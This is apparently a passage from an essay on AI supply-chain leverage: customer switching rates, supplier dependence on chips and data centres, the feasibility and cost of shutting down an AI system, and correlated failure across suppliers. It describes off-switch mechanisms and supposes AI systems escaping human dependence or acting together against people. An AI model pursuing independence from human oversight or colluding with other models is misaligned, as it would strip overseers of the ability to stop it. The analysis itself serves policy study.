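A country with no substitute for 40 per cent of the work would do better to accept a demand that cost it 1 per cent of its annual output than to face a three-month cut-off. If only 5 per cent had no substitute, it could refuse. A supplier that carries out its threat even once gives all its customers a reason to look for substitutes, as American licensing rules led Samsung and SK Hynix to test Chinese machines. Leverage through AI would therefore shrink with use, as it did for earlier powers, at a rate that depends on how hard it is to switch.

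### How easily customers could switch

Businesses have changed their favourite AI supplier quickly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives these shares of business spending on language models.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

No company on this list could count on its customers to keep spending with it. But the three together gained share, and all are American, so the US government could in principle give orders to the companies that receive nearly nine-tenths of the spending. Businesses also tend to add suppliers instead of dropping them, and only 11 per cent of teams changed supplier within a year.

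Turnover is faster on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send work to hundreds of models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the leading model there usually lost its place within a few months. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar ability, yet they handled less than 30 per cent of the traffic. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports a later shift. Traffic to closed models from the four leading American developers almost tripled between January and July 2026, but their share of OpenRouter's total fell from 62 to 23 per cent.

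These figures probably make switching look easier than it is for most businesses. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to be able to switch, while large companies move more slowly. A company that changes supplier may have to reconnect its software, set up permissions again and leave behind the history that made the old model useful. Taboga notes that a big enough saving can outweigh these difficulties, citing Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

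Many companies also have little practice with a second model. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one in any given month, and most of the others relied on one for over 90 per cent of their use. Individuals are more flexible. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of 170 surveyed users of AI chat assistants used at least two, though the group was unusually tech-savvy.

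Open-weight models are getting closer to the best closed ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites British government tests of hacking ability in which leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), physicists put the general lag at six months to a year and find open models noticeably less useful for their own work. A business that had to go back to the abilities of six months ago could still do most of what it did then, but it would lose the work it had built around newer abilities.

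Falling prices also limit how long a supplier can exploit a lead. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches the score, but less than fivefold a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that companies can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors catch up. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what real work costs, and a customer who always needs the newest model gains less from these price cuts.

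Open-weight models can hold down a supplier's prices even if no customers switch to them, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026). But leaving a supplier can become harder even as prices fall, because the supplier stores more and more of the customer's data and working memory.

A substitute also needs computers to run on. Taboga reports that Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone who wanted it. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped taking new customers for its $200 subscription in September 2026 for a similar reason. If a supplier with 40 per cent of the market shut down, its rivals would need two-thirds more capacity to take over all its work. Customers might therefore have no substitute for the first few months, despite the many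 good models on the market.

Cheaper AI also encourages people to rely on it for more things, which can outweigh the benefit of better substitutes. If the share of output that depended on one supplier rose from 20 to 60 per cent, while the share of that output with no substitute fell from 40 to 20 per cent, a three-month cut-off would reduce annual output by 3 per cent instead of 2.

### What an AI actor needs from others

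Hirschman's reasoning also applies to the supplier, which loses money when it cuts off a customer. AI companies have large bills to pay: Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. States also depend on chip suppliers, and Stewart cites research that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in that supply.

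Data centres also give other governments leverage over AI companies. A typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Before construction, a company can demand low taxes by threatening to build elsewhere. Once the centre is built, the company would rather pay more tax than abandon it. Oil companies faced the same problem, known as the obsolescing bargain. An AI company could spread its centres across several countries, but then more governments would have leverage over part of its business.

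Even small towns can limit an AI company's expansion, since local opposition has delayed or blocked some data centres. Such opposition is more likely to slow the company's growth than to shut down what it already runs. The company can also look for towns that want the tax revenue.

An AI actor would escape much of this dependence if machines could build chip factories and power stations without human workers. Until then, many people could refuse to supply something it needs. Chip engineers and power company staff would have more leverage than most because they would be the hardest to replace.

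### Whether anyone could use an off switch

AI developers can already stop their own models quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards that begin in training, which now takes place without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if that system fails.

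Control Room covers OpenAI's research, where the company mainly loses time and computing power when it stops a job. Stopping a model that hospitals and banks use every day would harm their patients and customers, so a government with a clear legal right to order it might still not dare to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough, along with the difficulty of detecting a problem and of stopping systems spread over many places.

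Suppose the government of a country with an income of $1 trillion suspects that an AI system will do $1 trillion of damage. Switching the system off makes sense if the chance of that damage, multiplied by $1 trillion, is greater than the cost of the shutdown.

| Output that relies on the system | Share of that with no substitute | Length of shutdown | Cost | Chance of damage needed to justify it |
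|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Three months | $20 billion | 2% |
| 60% | 80% | One year | $480 billion | 48% |
| 60% | 5% | One year | $30 billion | 3% |

Good fallbacks would let the government act on a much weaker warning, even if the country relied on AI just as heavily. Without them, it would have to wait until the chance of disaster was nearly 50%.

In two disputes, the American government's ability to drop a supplier depended on whether it had alternatives. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other companies sold comparable models. Trump's 2025 threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts was hard to carry out because no other company could readily replace it.

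### Whether rivals would act separately

A second supplier protects a customer only if it does not fail at the same time as the first. If three suppliers each have a 5 per cent chance of cutting a country off in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in 8,000 when they decide independently and one in 20 when they always act together.

Companies that normally compete can cooperate when it suits them, as the big oil companies did when they boycotted Iran in 1951. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman has discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival AI companies. Such a pause would slow the development of new models without cutting off existing customers. There would be good reasons for it, but companies that can agree on a pause might also be able to coordinate in other ways. A government can also make suppliers act together by giving them all the same order,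 so a country that buys from three American companies is still exposed to decisions by the US government.

The models might also behave alike. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. The verdicts on GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6-Plus, which come from different Chinese companies, had a concordance of 0.80, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Doctors who checked one model's answer against the other's would therefore miss some mistakes that both had made. This is evidence that models can share weaknesses, not that they would work together against people. If models did work together in that way, a country would get little protection from buying from several suppliers or from running an open-weight model on its own computers. It would need fallbacks that worked without AI, such as staff who still knew how to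 do the job.
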